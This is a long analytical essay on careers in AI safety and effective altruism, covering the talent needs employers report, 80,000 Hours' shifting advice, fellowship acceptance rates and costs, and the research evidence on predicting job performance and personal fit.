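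AI tools may be making this worse. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and produce code that others have to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work. This is nearly the reverse of the demand that MATS found in 2024, and people who train for the current job market may face a different one when they finish. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the predictions from its earlier interviews were.

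MATS trains researchers and depends on donations, so it has an interest in reporting that the field needs talent. But the finding that employers can't absorb the juniors they already have doesn't obviously serve that interest. About 18 months after the 2024 report, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that, given the shortage of managers, attracting Amplifiers was an easy way to improve the field. Management is also easier to learn outside the field than AI safety research is, so experienced managers from other industries may have a better chance than their CVs suggest.

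Few candidates for policy work have both knowledge of AI and experience of government. Interviewees told MATS Research that many strong technical candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and can't learn all of it from books. Someone who has spent ten years in a ministry or a congressional office may therefore have less to learn than a programmer with an interest in politics. But MATS did only a few interviews about governance, and there is very little other public evidence on what policy organisations need.

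Operations remains hard to staff, eight years after it topped the list. In April 2026, at least three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum were complaints about how hard it is to hire for operations or for programmes that bring newcomers into the field. Many openings attract hundreds of applicants, but employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who know little about AI safety. Finance and legal work are less affected, because an outsider can do them without much background in AI safety.

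The evidence on founders and leaders is the weakest. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from one meeting and seven from other organisations, though most of the other organisations contacted didn't reply. Respondents considered leadership and strategy the most valuable skills to recruit for, but across effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety specifically. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many capable founders seek backing and fail to get it, so it is unclear whether the field lacks founders or lacks support for those it has.

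### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours featured earning to give prominently in its first years. It had salary figures and MacAskill's argument, but it hadn't yet surveyed employers about whether they needed money or people. The argument could show that some people should earn to give, but not how many. The idea was prominent in good part because it was new, and 80,000 Hours later regretted that the public had come to identify it with this one piece of advice.

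In July 2015 MacAskill announced on the 80,000 Hours website that the organisation thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. This was mainly the staff's judgement, made a year before their first survey of employers, but later surveys supported it. In 2017, leaders of organisations thought that doubling the talent pool would let them do 49% more good, and doubling their funding 28% more. These are averages weighted by organisation size, and only 18 people answered.

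In 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 22 people who were earning to give about how much they expected to donate, with a response rate above 90%. After updates in 2017, the group was giving $11.1 million a year and expected to reach $38.7 million in five years, which is growth of 28% a year. But many organisations in the field had been growing by more than 50% a year. At those rates, donations would grow to 3.5 times their starting level in five years, and budgets to 7.6 times theirs. 80,000 Hours warned that the organisations might run short of money if they didn't find new donors. This evidence supported having a minority of people earn to give, and it was a poor reason to discourage those who already gave a lot.

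In the "talent gap" years that followed, 80,000 Hours told readers that the best organisations lacked talent more than money, and published the large sums that leaders would give up for a recent hire. It added that these jobs were not for most people, but the headline figures were much more memorable. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders*, a reader called it a paradox that the organisations needed talent while many people in the movement couldn't get hired, and wondered why 80,000 Hours was still so negative about earning to give.

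The surveys showed that organisations valued certain colleagues very highly and struggled to find more like them. Many people took a broader claim from this evidence, but it didn't show that a typical reader could fill the gap, or that someone who failed to get such a job should keep applying instead of earning and donating. The correction of April 2019 stopped referring to talent gaps in general and recommended naming the specific skills that a particular problem needs. That advice fitted the surveys much better, since they reported both a shortage of managers and a surplus of philosophers.

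Most recently, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, before governments had settled laws and norms for them. It would keep its older articles online but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

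Surveys of employers can't settle whether this was right. Leaders already favoured long-term work. In 2018, 18 of 27 thought the movement's Long-Term Future Fund was the most cost-effective of its four funds, although in a survey of 1,450 members of the wider movement the year before, 41% had named poverty as their top priority. But many of the leaders worked on long-term problems themselves, so they were partly endorsing their own jobs. The better evidence for the change is how small the field is compared with the industry it is trying to make safer. It has one or two thousand people, which is very few if powerful AI is likely soon. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, according to a reader's comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

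Critics mostly accepted that AI was important but objected to what 80,000 Hours was giving up. One commenter argued that it should have set up a separate organisation for AI, because newer groups couldn't quickly replace a trusted website with thirteen years of work behind it. The commenter added that if AI might transform the world within five years, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics, including those who doubted the forecast, would be needed more than ever. 80,000 Hours replied that it would still cover work on those risks where they affected how well the transition to advanced AI went, and that it had to decide where its limited staff time would do the most good.

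The plan also depends on whether employers can use the new recruits. MATS's interviews at the end of that year suggest that another hundred beginners would mostly end up waiting for supervision, while a few experienced managers could shorten the wait. The evidence for concentrating on AI is therefore stronger when advising mid-career people than when advising students, who make up much of 80,000 Hours' traditional audience.

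## Who gets in: programme records, hiring records and personal circumstances

Most newcomers compete for a place in a training programme before they compete for a job. MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows where the rest dropped out:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
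| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The second stage, in which a language model graded applications, eliminated the most people (1,187). Of the applicants who ticked experimental research as an interest, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who ticked policy and strategy, though people could tick several. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted a third of them.

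In a wider analysis, MATS found that repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved between applications, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied, so this doesn't show how much reapplying helps a given person.

SPAR is a larger, part-time research programme that people can join from home. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8%. Many of the extra applications were weak, so a serious applicant's chances have probably fallen less than you would expect from the totals.

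Smaller fellowships are about as selective as MATS or more so. The Existential Risk Alliance took 31 people from 631 applications (4.9%) in an earlier summer round. It took more people than it had planned because the applications were so good. Pivotal's research fellowship accepts roughly 3.5% of applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships accept under 3%, yet many take fewer people than they have room for.

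The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although some will complete more than one. That is about twice the 1,100 people whom *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in the whole field. There are few entry-level jobs for them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* looked at public job adverts from eight AI safety organisations and classed only 6% of the roles as open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and many jobs are never advertised.

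### What happens to alumni

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in the field, though it gave a figure of about 80% when advertising its summer programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of several fellowships through LinkedIn and found a similar share, but it missed everyone who hadn't listed the fellowship on their profile.

People can work in the field without having a job there. MATS followed up the people who stayed on for a second phase of the programme in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had found no employment by December.

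Survey results also depend on who replies, and alumni with good news are more likely to do so. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and the cohort figures in MATS (2026) imply that about 95% of 106 respondents worked for an AI safety organisation. The summary beneath those figures gives a range of 50 to 80% or more, so the data need checking. Respondents most often said that MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills (32 people) or strengthening their CV (30).

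Kairos traced about 80 people from all its programmes to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It considers this a conservative count, but doesn't say how many people took part.

None of these figures measures what a programme achieves. Fellowships choose people who are already able and keen, and many of them would have entered the field anyway, so a programme could have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing.

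Applicants who narrowly missed a place make a better comparison. Application details explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts that MATS analysed, so the last people accepted and the first people rejected are probably about equally good. If those accepted are more likely to be working in the field two years later, the programme probably made the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a jump in outcomes at the admission threshold.

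MATS could start by comparing the people it made offers to with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Suppose that after two years 75% of those with offers work in the field, and 60% of those on the waiting list do. The difference of 15 percentage points would suggest that about 19 of the 126 fellows work in the field because of the programme. But with groups this small the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so programmes would need to pool several cohorts. Some people on the waiting list would also join other fellowships, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

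Such a study would cover only borderline applicants. The strongest fellows may gain less, because they would probably have succeeded anyway, or more, because they make better use of a good mentor. It also would not show whether an employer who hired a MATS fellow could have hired someone just as good. No major fellowship in the field seems to have published even the simple version, although they all have lists of the people they turned down.

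### Hiring rounds and a year of applications

Employers publish less about selection than training programmes do. The Centre for the Governance of AI's job advert *Hiring Associate* describes the challenge of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, or 0.2%. This is only a rough indication of scale, because an advert isn't a record of an actual application round.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published in early 2019, is a detailed account by a pseudonymous medical graduate from Germany who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In twelve months they applied for 20 positions in long-term risk work, grantmaking and effective altruism organisations, and received no offers. The hours listed for each application add up to 298, or about seven and a half working weeks. The longest application, for a research programme at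 the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours. Searching for jobs and looking into visas roughly doubled the total.

Not all 20 applications ended in rejection, since the candidate dropped out of three, never heard back from one organisation, and applied to another that decided to hire nobody. They also reached the last stage for several jobs, which encouraged them to keep applying. They had believed that organisations were desperate for talent and would be easy to get hired by, so they put off looking for work in biosecurity, where they would have had to find the openings themselves.

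Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy and had managed its 2018 recruitment of research analysts, replied that the organisation had turned away many people with impressive CVs. He thought there were plenty of strong candidates, but that Open Philanthropy could use few of them. He still wanted people to apply, and mentioned recent hires who said they probably wouldn't have applied without Open Philanthropy's encouragement.

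Other applicants replied with their records. One had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and got a place on the Future of Humanity Institute programme that had rejected the author. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus a paid trial of a week and a half, and got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A third had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. The author acknowledged that people who write about their job search are unlikely to be typical. One commenter pointed out that scientists leaving a PhD often apply for dozens of posts, so a long search isn't unique to this field.

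### What an application costs

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats an application as a bet. Its value is

P × (F + I − A) + L − C

where P is the chance of acceptance, F the stipend and benefits, I the value of contacts, mentoring and impact, and A the value of what the applicant would otherwise do during the fellowship. L is the value of what they learn by applying, and C is the cost of their time.

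One of Pivotal's hypothetical applicants has a job and values her time at £60 an hour. She has a 10% chance of getting a fellowship worth £7,500. She values its other benefits at £10,000 but would give up £16,000 of income to take it, so her net gain from getting it would be £1,500. If she spends three hours on the application, she uses £180 of her time. Pivotal's calculation also includes a term, L, which it sets at £10. The expected value of applying is therefore 0.1 × £1,500 + £10 − £180, a loss of £20. If she finishes in two hours, she has an expected gain of £40.

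The result depends heavily on I, which is a guess. If she values the other benefits at £12,000, the three-hour application is worth £180. The calculation is most useful for finding out what an applicant would have to believe to make applying worthwhile.

A reader who was applying for such posts thought the model too favourable, because someone already sending as many applications as they can manage has to give up another one, perhaps with better odds. An average chance of 3.5% may also combine a few people with a good chance and many with almost none. Pivotal replied that the fellowship lasts over a hundred times as long as the application, so applicants should think hardest about what they would otherwise do in those months.

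The reader also questioned how much people learn from a rejection, since most fellowships give no feedback. Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that they are a strong candidate, with a 20% chance of acceptance each time, or an ordinary one, with a 1% chance. One rejection lowers the probability that they are strong only from 50% to 45%, and five independent rejections lower it to 26%. An invitation to a work test or interview is much more informative, because far fewer applicants reach that stage. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, provides template letters that would at least direct people to other programmes and ways to improve.

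Some applications take much longer than Pivotal's two to four hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test.

Most MATS applicants spend less, because they drop out earlier. MATS now estimates one to two hours for the general form. The average on the summer 2026 figures is about 7.5 hours, assuming everyone spends two hours on the form, those who reach the mentor stage spend 13 more, and those who get a work test spend another three. With one offer for every 17 or 18 applicants, applicants collectively spend roughly 130 hours per offer. Later applications can be quicker, because applicants can reuse their answers to similar questions from other fellowships.

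### Money, family and health

Savings affect who can keep applying. The successful applicant who had spent 101 hours on applications had more than $10,000 to live on and could have moved back in with their parents. The applicant also spent between $1,000 and $5,000 on a trip to a conference in San Francisco for career advice. Open Philanthropy pays candidates for its remote work tests, partly so that people without savings can complete them. But only four of the 20 processes in the 2019 account paid the candidate.

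Timing can be as much of a problem as money. *On failing to get EA jobs*, by someone who applied to many programmes in 2024, complains that a lot of them don't finish admissions until May. A student who needs an income by the summer may have to accept another job before hearing back.

The fellowships are often affordable. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. The months afterwards are harder to plan for, as they were for the 17% without a job in 2024. Someone who leaves a job for a twelve-week fellowship should probably have enough savings for a job search of five or six months, or an employer who will take them back.

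Programmes don't publish results for parents or carers, so there is very little evidence about people with dependants. Spending twelve weeks in Berkeley or London is plainly harder for a parent than for a recent graduate, even with free housing. Pivotal's formula counts every pound equally, but Pivotal warns that giving up salary is different for someone who may then be unable to pay the rent. Someone in that position can test their interest through a part-time programme from home without risking their family's income.

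Repeated rejection can also damage health. The person in the 2019 discussion who had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications said the search had worsened their depression and anxiety and left them disillusioned about contributing at all. We can't tell from one account how common this is. Pivotal suggests that people who find applications very unpleasant should value their time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour even if they are unemployed. At that rate a three-hour application takes £600 worth of time, so only the most promising ones are worth making.

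### Country, age and experience

Nationality restricts access to policy work more than to research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that policy jobs are often tied to Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. The German graduate gave up on one senior job because of visa problems, after spending much longer researching visas than working on the application. MATS covers the cost of a J-1 visa, which admits exchange visitors to the United States, but a later employer may need to sponsor a different visa.

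No programme seems to publish acceptance rates by age. Pivotal says its fellows have ranged from first-term undergraduates to software engineers with decades in industry. Employers who are short of managers value experience, but they usually want commitment to the cause as well, so experience doesn't guarantee a quick move.

A few programmes now serve people with established careers. OpenAI opened a safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Kairos plans workshops for mid-career people and runs a residency for generalists, who organise and manage rather than do research. MATS has a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. A mid-career manager may do better there than in a research fellowship, where they would compete with recent graduates on research skills.

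People who can't relocate have fewer options, but MATS allows remote participation if the mentor agrees, and Kairos is mainly a remote organisation. In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd suggested three ways to help without changing jobs: donate, correct misconceptions about AI, and build political support for caution. As an example of what donors could support, he said METR had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter. Extra money would help METR only if it could find more people to hire.

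### Todd's three scenarios

In the same interview, recorded in May 2026, Todd based his career advice on three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks. In the fastest, artificial general intelligence arrives by 2029, and in the slowest, progress stalls for decades. The third is in between. Todd doesn't think everyone has to plan for the fastest scenario, because people differ in how much they can do now.

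A recent graduate has little influence and could gain a lot by training. A senior government official already has influence, may be near the peak of it, and could lose it by waiting. The table uses invented figures to show how this affects the choice between working now and training first. It assumes that training takes five years and that neither person produces anything during that time. Training raises the graduate's output from 1 unit of value a year to 4, and the official's from 10 to 11.

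| Years in which work can still matter | Graduate starts now | Graduate trains first | Official acts now | Official trains first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 275 |

The official should act now in every scenario. The graduate should start now only if there are three years left. Training loses the graduate 3 units in that scenario but gains 10 if there are ten years. If those are the only two possibilities, the graduate should train unless the three-year scenario is more than 77% likely. But work done shortly before powerful AI arrives might matter much more than work done in a quieter period. If each year of work were worth five times as much in the three-year scenario, the graduate should start now once that scenario was more than 40% likely.

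Todd also says people can move into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He recommends a short course, conversations with people at the organisations they hope to join, and a project to show employers. Kairos has some evidence that supports this. It now thinks its most promising participants start having an impact in about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to estimate.

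This applies to perhaps the top tenth of people in SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mostly to a greater sense of urgency, and some of these people dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. The estimate shows how fast talented people can move if they take large risks. For everyone else, the acceptance rates are a better guide than "a couple of months". Todd was also promoting a new careers book when he gave the interview.

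### Training for work that AI may take over

AI systems already do part of the work that newcomers train for. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Todd that AI tools were doing more and more of their research independently. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Forecasters whom Todd considers well calibrated gave a 10% chance that this would begin in 2026.

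These are impressions and forecasts about AI research in general, many of them from people whose companies sell the tools. Alignment research uses much of the same coding and experimentation, so AI can presumably speed up those parts too. Other parts are harder to hand over to AI because no simple test shows whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable system.

Automation has so far made things harder for entrants, according to MATS Research's interviews with employers. Beginners could once prove themselves by running routine experiments for senior researchers, who can now give many of those tasks to AI systems.

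Todd is less gloomy about jobs as a whole. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI has made them more productive without replacing them, and their numbers in the United States have grown. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when people began banking on their phones. But both examples cover all workers in an occupation, and a profession can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

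The bank tellers also show why the length of training matters. Someone who trained for a year at the start of those 20 years would have had a long career, but someone who qualified near the end would not. Nobody knows whether AI safety research is near the start or the end of a similar period, so starting a six-year doctorate is riskier than joining a three-month fellowship.

Students can reduce the gamble by choosing training that produces something useful before it ends, such as a doctorate that yields publishable safety research in its first year, and by deciding each year whether to continue. They should also practise skills that become more valuable as AI gets better at other work. Todd's examples include reviewing AI output, managing people and making judgements in messy situations. A doctorate spent mostly running experiments that someone else designed offers little practice in any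 of these.

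## How far a person's talents can be judged in advance

How well a person does a job could matter more than which kind of job they choose. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats fit as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Fit here means a person's productivity in a job divided by that of the average person likely to take it, so average productivity gives a fit of 1. Suppose the best 30% of policy analysts produce twice as much as the average analyst. Someone who expects to be among them, but would be an average researcher, should choose policy unless average research is worth more than twice as much as average policy work.

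The advantage of good fit depends on how unequal people's output is. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions, making them about five times as productive as the average person in their field.

Take a graduate who would be an average researcher but might be an outstanding journalist. In this invented example, an average researcher produces 2 units of value a year and an average journalist produces 1. If the top tenth of journalists produce half the total, they average 5 units each and everyone else averages 0.56. If she knew she would reach the top tenth, she should choose journalism. If her chance of reaching it is q, she can expect

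5q + 0.56(1 − q)

units a year, which is more than 2 only if q is at least about a third. And if the top tenth of journalists produced only 1.6 times the average, she should choose research even if she were certain to be one of them. So she needs to know how unequal journalists are and how well anyone can predict who will excel.

### How unequal performance is

Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving and Benjamin Todd reviewed the research on both questions. The table gives some of the figures collected by Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*

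| Measure | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Not given | Over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 68% | 46% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 34% | 7% |
| Papers by the same scientists | 24% | 4% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 16% | 1.9% |
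| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 13% | 1.5% |

The shares in the table's last two rows are about half those that Daniel and Todd published, because the published shares can't be right. They credit the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs with 3.7% of output, but by their own figures even the best worker in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median, so the top 1% can't produce much more than 2%. The lower shares in the table follow from the review's figures for the spread of output, assuming a bell curve. Daniel and Todd do warn readers to check specific numbers before relying on them. The correction makes output in ordinary jobs look more equal and fit look less important.

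The groups also differ because the bestseller figures cover only authors who spent at least six weeks on the list. Inequality tends to be greater within such elite groups.

Some measures of performance reflect popularity more than ability. Commenters on *How much does performance differ between people?* pointed out that a slightly better author with slightly better marketing can sell vastly more books. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, but a local landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper. In long-term risk work, writing for a mass audience is probably more like the textbook market and running a payroll more like landscaping.

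Another commenter asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist with 1,000 times the citations. The answer is no if a less famous scientist would have produced a paper almost as good. Daniel replied that people trying to improve the world should care about results, whatever produced them. But citations are a proxy for the results that matter here, so a large gap in citations may exaggerate the gap in value.

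### Skill and luck

A lottery produces very unequal results, but every ticket has the same chance of winning. Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish inequality people can see afterwards from inequality they could have predicted, and only predictable inequality can help someone choose a career.

A trait that predicts performance may still be little help in identifying who will do far better than others. Suppose performance equals intelligence multiplied by luck, and a few people have enormous luck. Performance will be very unequal, and more intelligent people will do better on average. But the best forecast for each person is their intelligence multiplied by average luck. If intelligence follows a bell curve, so do the forecasts, and nobody can identify the extreme successes in advance.

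Differences between people are more predictable when success depends on many measurable abilities that multiply together. If a project has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, a person with a 90% chance of completing each step finishes 35% of projects, while someone with a 95% chance finishes 60%. The gaps stay small if the abilities add up instead, and the evidence on ordinary jobs mostly supports addition. Multiplying just two abilities doesn't create great inequality either. When one commenter simulated the product of two traits distributed like IQ, the top 1% accounted for 1.6% of the total.

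Science is the field with the best evidence that large differences can be partly predicted. Daniel and Todd rely mainly on a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who analysed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. The study models a paper's citations as the scientist's ability factor multiplied by luck. Luck explains most of the difference between single papers, but it largely averages out over a career. The top tenth of scientists by ability could expect about twice the average number of citations per paper.

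Estimates of ability from early papers predicted later Nobel prizes better than total citations did. But when Sinatra and colleagues used scientists' first 20 papers to forecast a standard citation score, they were badly wrong for about 40% of the most prolific scientists. The method also counts citations ten years after publication, so a forecast based on someone's first six years of work can't be made until 16 years after they start. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit early.

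In mathematics, competition results at school give some earlier indication of research success. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, each extra point (out of 42) was associated with 4.5% more citations later. Compounded, a ten-point lead would imply about 55% more.

Daniel and Todd still guess that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work, although the review made them slightly less confident. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd suggests that in fields like scientific research, a small improvement in fit could justify changing path, because moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. That may be too optimistic for science. In Sinatra's data, a scientist at the 90th percentile has only about one and a half times the citations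 of one at the 80th, even with hindsight.

### What selection tests predict

Employers have tested applicants for a century, and psychologists have measured the tests' predictive validity, which is the correlation between test scores and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly.

The most influential summary was Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 meta-analysis of many earlier studies. It put the validity of general mental ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, at 0.51. A 2016 update by Schmidt and others raised this to 0.65, the highest of 31 predictors. But a 1989 analysis of broadly the same data as Schmidt and Hunter's had found only 0.22. Much of the disagreement concerns a statistical correction.

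Studies usually have performance ratings only for people whom an employer hired. If the employer hired those with high scores, the scores in the study vary less than they did among all the applicants, and this "range restriction" lowers the correlation. (Height matters in basketball, but it would predict little in a team where everyone is seven feet tall.) The usual correction estimates the validity among all applicants as

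Ur ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. An observed correlation of 0.25 rises to 0.36 if U is 1.5, but only to 0.27 if U is 1.1. Researchers often don't know U for each study, so their assumptions about it can change the result a great deal.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many of the underlying studies gave the test to existing staff, whom the employer had hired on other grounds. In such studies U is probably close to 1, so the team recommended no correction unless there was good evidence for one. They concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. 80,000 Hours'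 career guide lists their revised figures, including these:

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview, with answers rated against set criteria | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Biographical data that predicted success in the past | 0.38 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.25 |
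| Match between interests and job | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 |

Paul Sackett called the findings a "course correction" for his field, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychology. But Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the decision not to correct studies of existing staff. Critics also object that the new figure for cognitive ability does not account for job complexity. Schmidt and Hunter had found that ability matters more in complex jobs, which probably include most research on long-term risk. A high test score may therefore be more informative for that research than 0.31 suggests.

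For one candidate, even a correlation of 0.4 leaves a lot of uncertainty. It means the test accounts for 16% of the variation in performance (0.4 squared). If scores and performance both follow bell curves:

- A candidate who scores better than 84% of applicants still has about a one in three chance of performing below average.
- Of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher score turns out to be better 63% of the time.
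- A candidate in the top tenth on the test has a 27% chance of being in the top tenth at the job.

An employer who hires hundreds of people gains from odds like these, but the graduate in the earlier example chooses only once. If a test with a validity of 0.4 put her in the top tenth of would-be journalists, she could expect to produce about 1.7 units a year in journalism, not 5. She would produce 2 in research, so she should still choose that. If average research were worth only 1.5 units, she should choose journalism. Good fit can therefore outweigh a moderate difference between routes, but the evidence available in advance seldom justifies choosing a route that is several times worse on average.

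These studies also cover only the first couple of years in a job, and longer forecasts are probably less accurate. Performance depends partly on the workplace too. One study found that star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm hired them.

Newcomers can adapt some of these methods. 80,000 Hours suggests asking people who have recruited in a field which traits matter most, and then how the newcomer compares. This copies the structured interview, although nobody has shown that it works as well when the candidate arranges it. Years of experience predict performance only weakly (0.07), which is mildly encouraging for people changing career, but they would still need to learn what experienced colleagues know, because job knowledge is among the best predictors.

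### Matching interests to a job

Career tests often sort people into six interest types, known as Holland types after the psychologist John Holland, and recommend jobs that suit each type. 80,000 Hours cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 between this kind of match and performance. The link with job satisfaction is also weak.

A job that suits someone's personality can still harm them. Lewis Terman's study followed more than 1,000 gifted people from 1921 for the rest of their lives. "Enterprising" types who took high-pressure jobs that suited them, such as sales, were more likely than others to burn out and die young. 80,000 Hours regards this result as unusual, since a good match normally helps a little.

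80,000 Hours seems slightly harsh in dismissing interest matching as one of the worst predictors, since its validity of 0.24 isn't far below that of a cognitive ability test and is higher than that of an unstructured interview. But the evidence does rule out choosing a career based on a quiz. People also can't tell from interests as broad as "artistic" or "enterprising" whether they would enjoy spending a day checking code or reading draft legislation. 80,000 Hours thinks the best guide to whether work will satisfy people is how engaging they find it from hour to hour.

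### Building an aptitude first

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was then at Open Philanthropy, proposed an approach that requires less prediction. He advises people early in their careers to pick an aptitude, a kind of skill they could use in many jobs, and find out whether they are good at it. They can start in a job unrelated to long-term risk. The table gives four of his aptitudes and the signs he gives for being on track in each.

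| Aptitude | Where to develop it | Signs of being on track |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the big questions | A research job, or independent writing | New and important points that several well-informed people accept, and contacts who could lead to funding or a job |
| Communication | Journalism, public relations, blogging or podcasts | Success by the normal standards of the job, or a growing audience, within two to three years |
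| Running and building organisations | Almost any organisation, especially a small one that is growing | Raises, promotions and enthusiastic references from impressive colleagues |
| Political and bureaucratic work | A junior post in an institution where one could stay happily for years | Fast promotion by the institution's standards, at a pace one can sustain |

Karnofsky guesses that someone very well suited to research could mostly reach these milestones after a year of full-time independent work, or two to three years at one day a week. He expects many people to struggle to keep going because nobody sets them deadlines. The other aptitudes he describes include entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering and information security.

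In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky imagines two project managers, one hoping for a job at an effective altruist organisation and the other just wanting to become good at project management and find out whether it suits her. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has an unforeseen job that needs the same skills. The second manager's question, whether project management suited her, was more useful because she could answer it from her results at work.

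Someone who chooses a cause or path first might decide to work on AI policy, for example, and then look for a way in. Karnofsky thinks this is good advice too, but hard to act on when no suitable job is available. He says that most people's best guess about where they will be in ten years is wrong, and that people don't learn what kind of job they should have simply by having one in AI.

He starts with aptitudes mainly because he expects people's success within an aptitude to vary more than the value of different aptitudes. He offers this as an opinion. The selection research supports part of his case, since it shows how little anyone can tell about how well a person will do before they start work. It provides less evidence on whether differences in skill outweigh differences between causes.

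80,000 Hours described Karnofsky's advice as similar to its own in many ways but with a different emphasis. 80,000 Hours starts from promising paths and then compares how well they fit the person, but it accepts that a second-tier path can be better for someone who suits it much more. It would almost never encourage people to pursue a career they dislike. Karnofsky's employer was 80,000 Hours' largest funder at the time of the interview, so neither was an impartial judge of the other.

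The two approaches differ most for people who succeed at something with no obvious connection to long-term risk. If the work has no impact, being excellent at it doesn't help. Karnofsky replies that successful people can donate, influence others and stay ready to move if their skills are suddenly needed. He would rate such a person above someone barely holding on to a prestigious job in the field. But staying ready to move takes savings and a willingness to accept a large pay cut, and people may lose that willingness as they grow comfortable.

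One reader objected that looking for conventional success could lead people to take degrees they regret. The reader estimated that over 60% of the longtermists they knew with doctorates from leading universities regretted finishing. Karnofsky answered that he was generally sceptical of advanced degrees and had meant success as an early sign of fit, not a collection of credentials. Another reader said the advice had encouraged them to continue much as before. This reader thought people should also ask what needs to happen in the world and which skills that would take.

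### What cheap trials can teach

Both approaches recommend trying the work before making a long commitment. 80,000 Hours proposes a "ladder" of tests that starts with the cheapest:

1. Read about the job for two to five hours.
2. Spend a couple of hours talking to someone who does it.
3. Speak to three more people and read a book or two, which takes about 20 hours.
4. Do a relevant project for one to four weeks.
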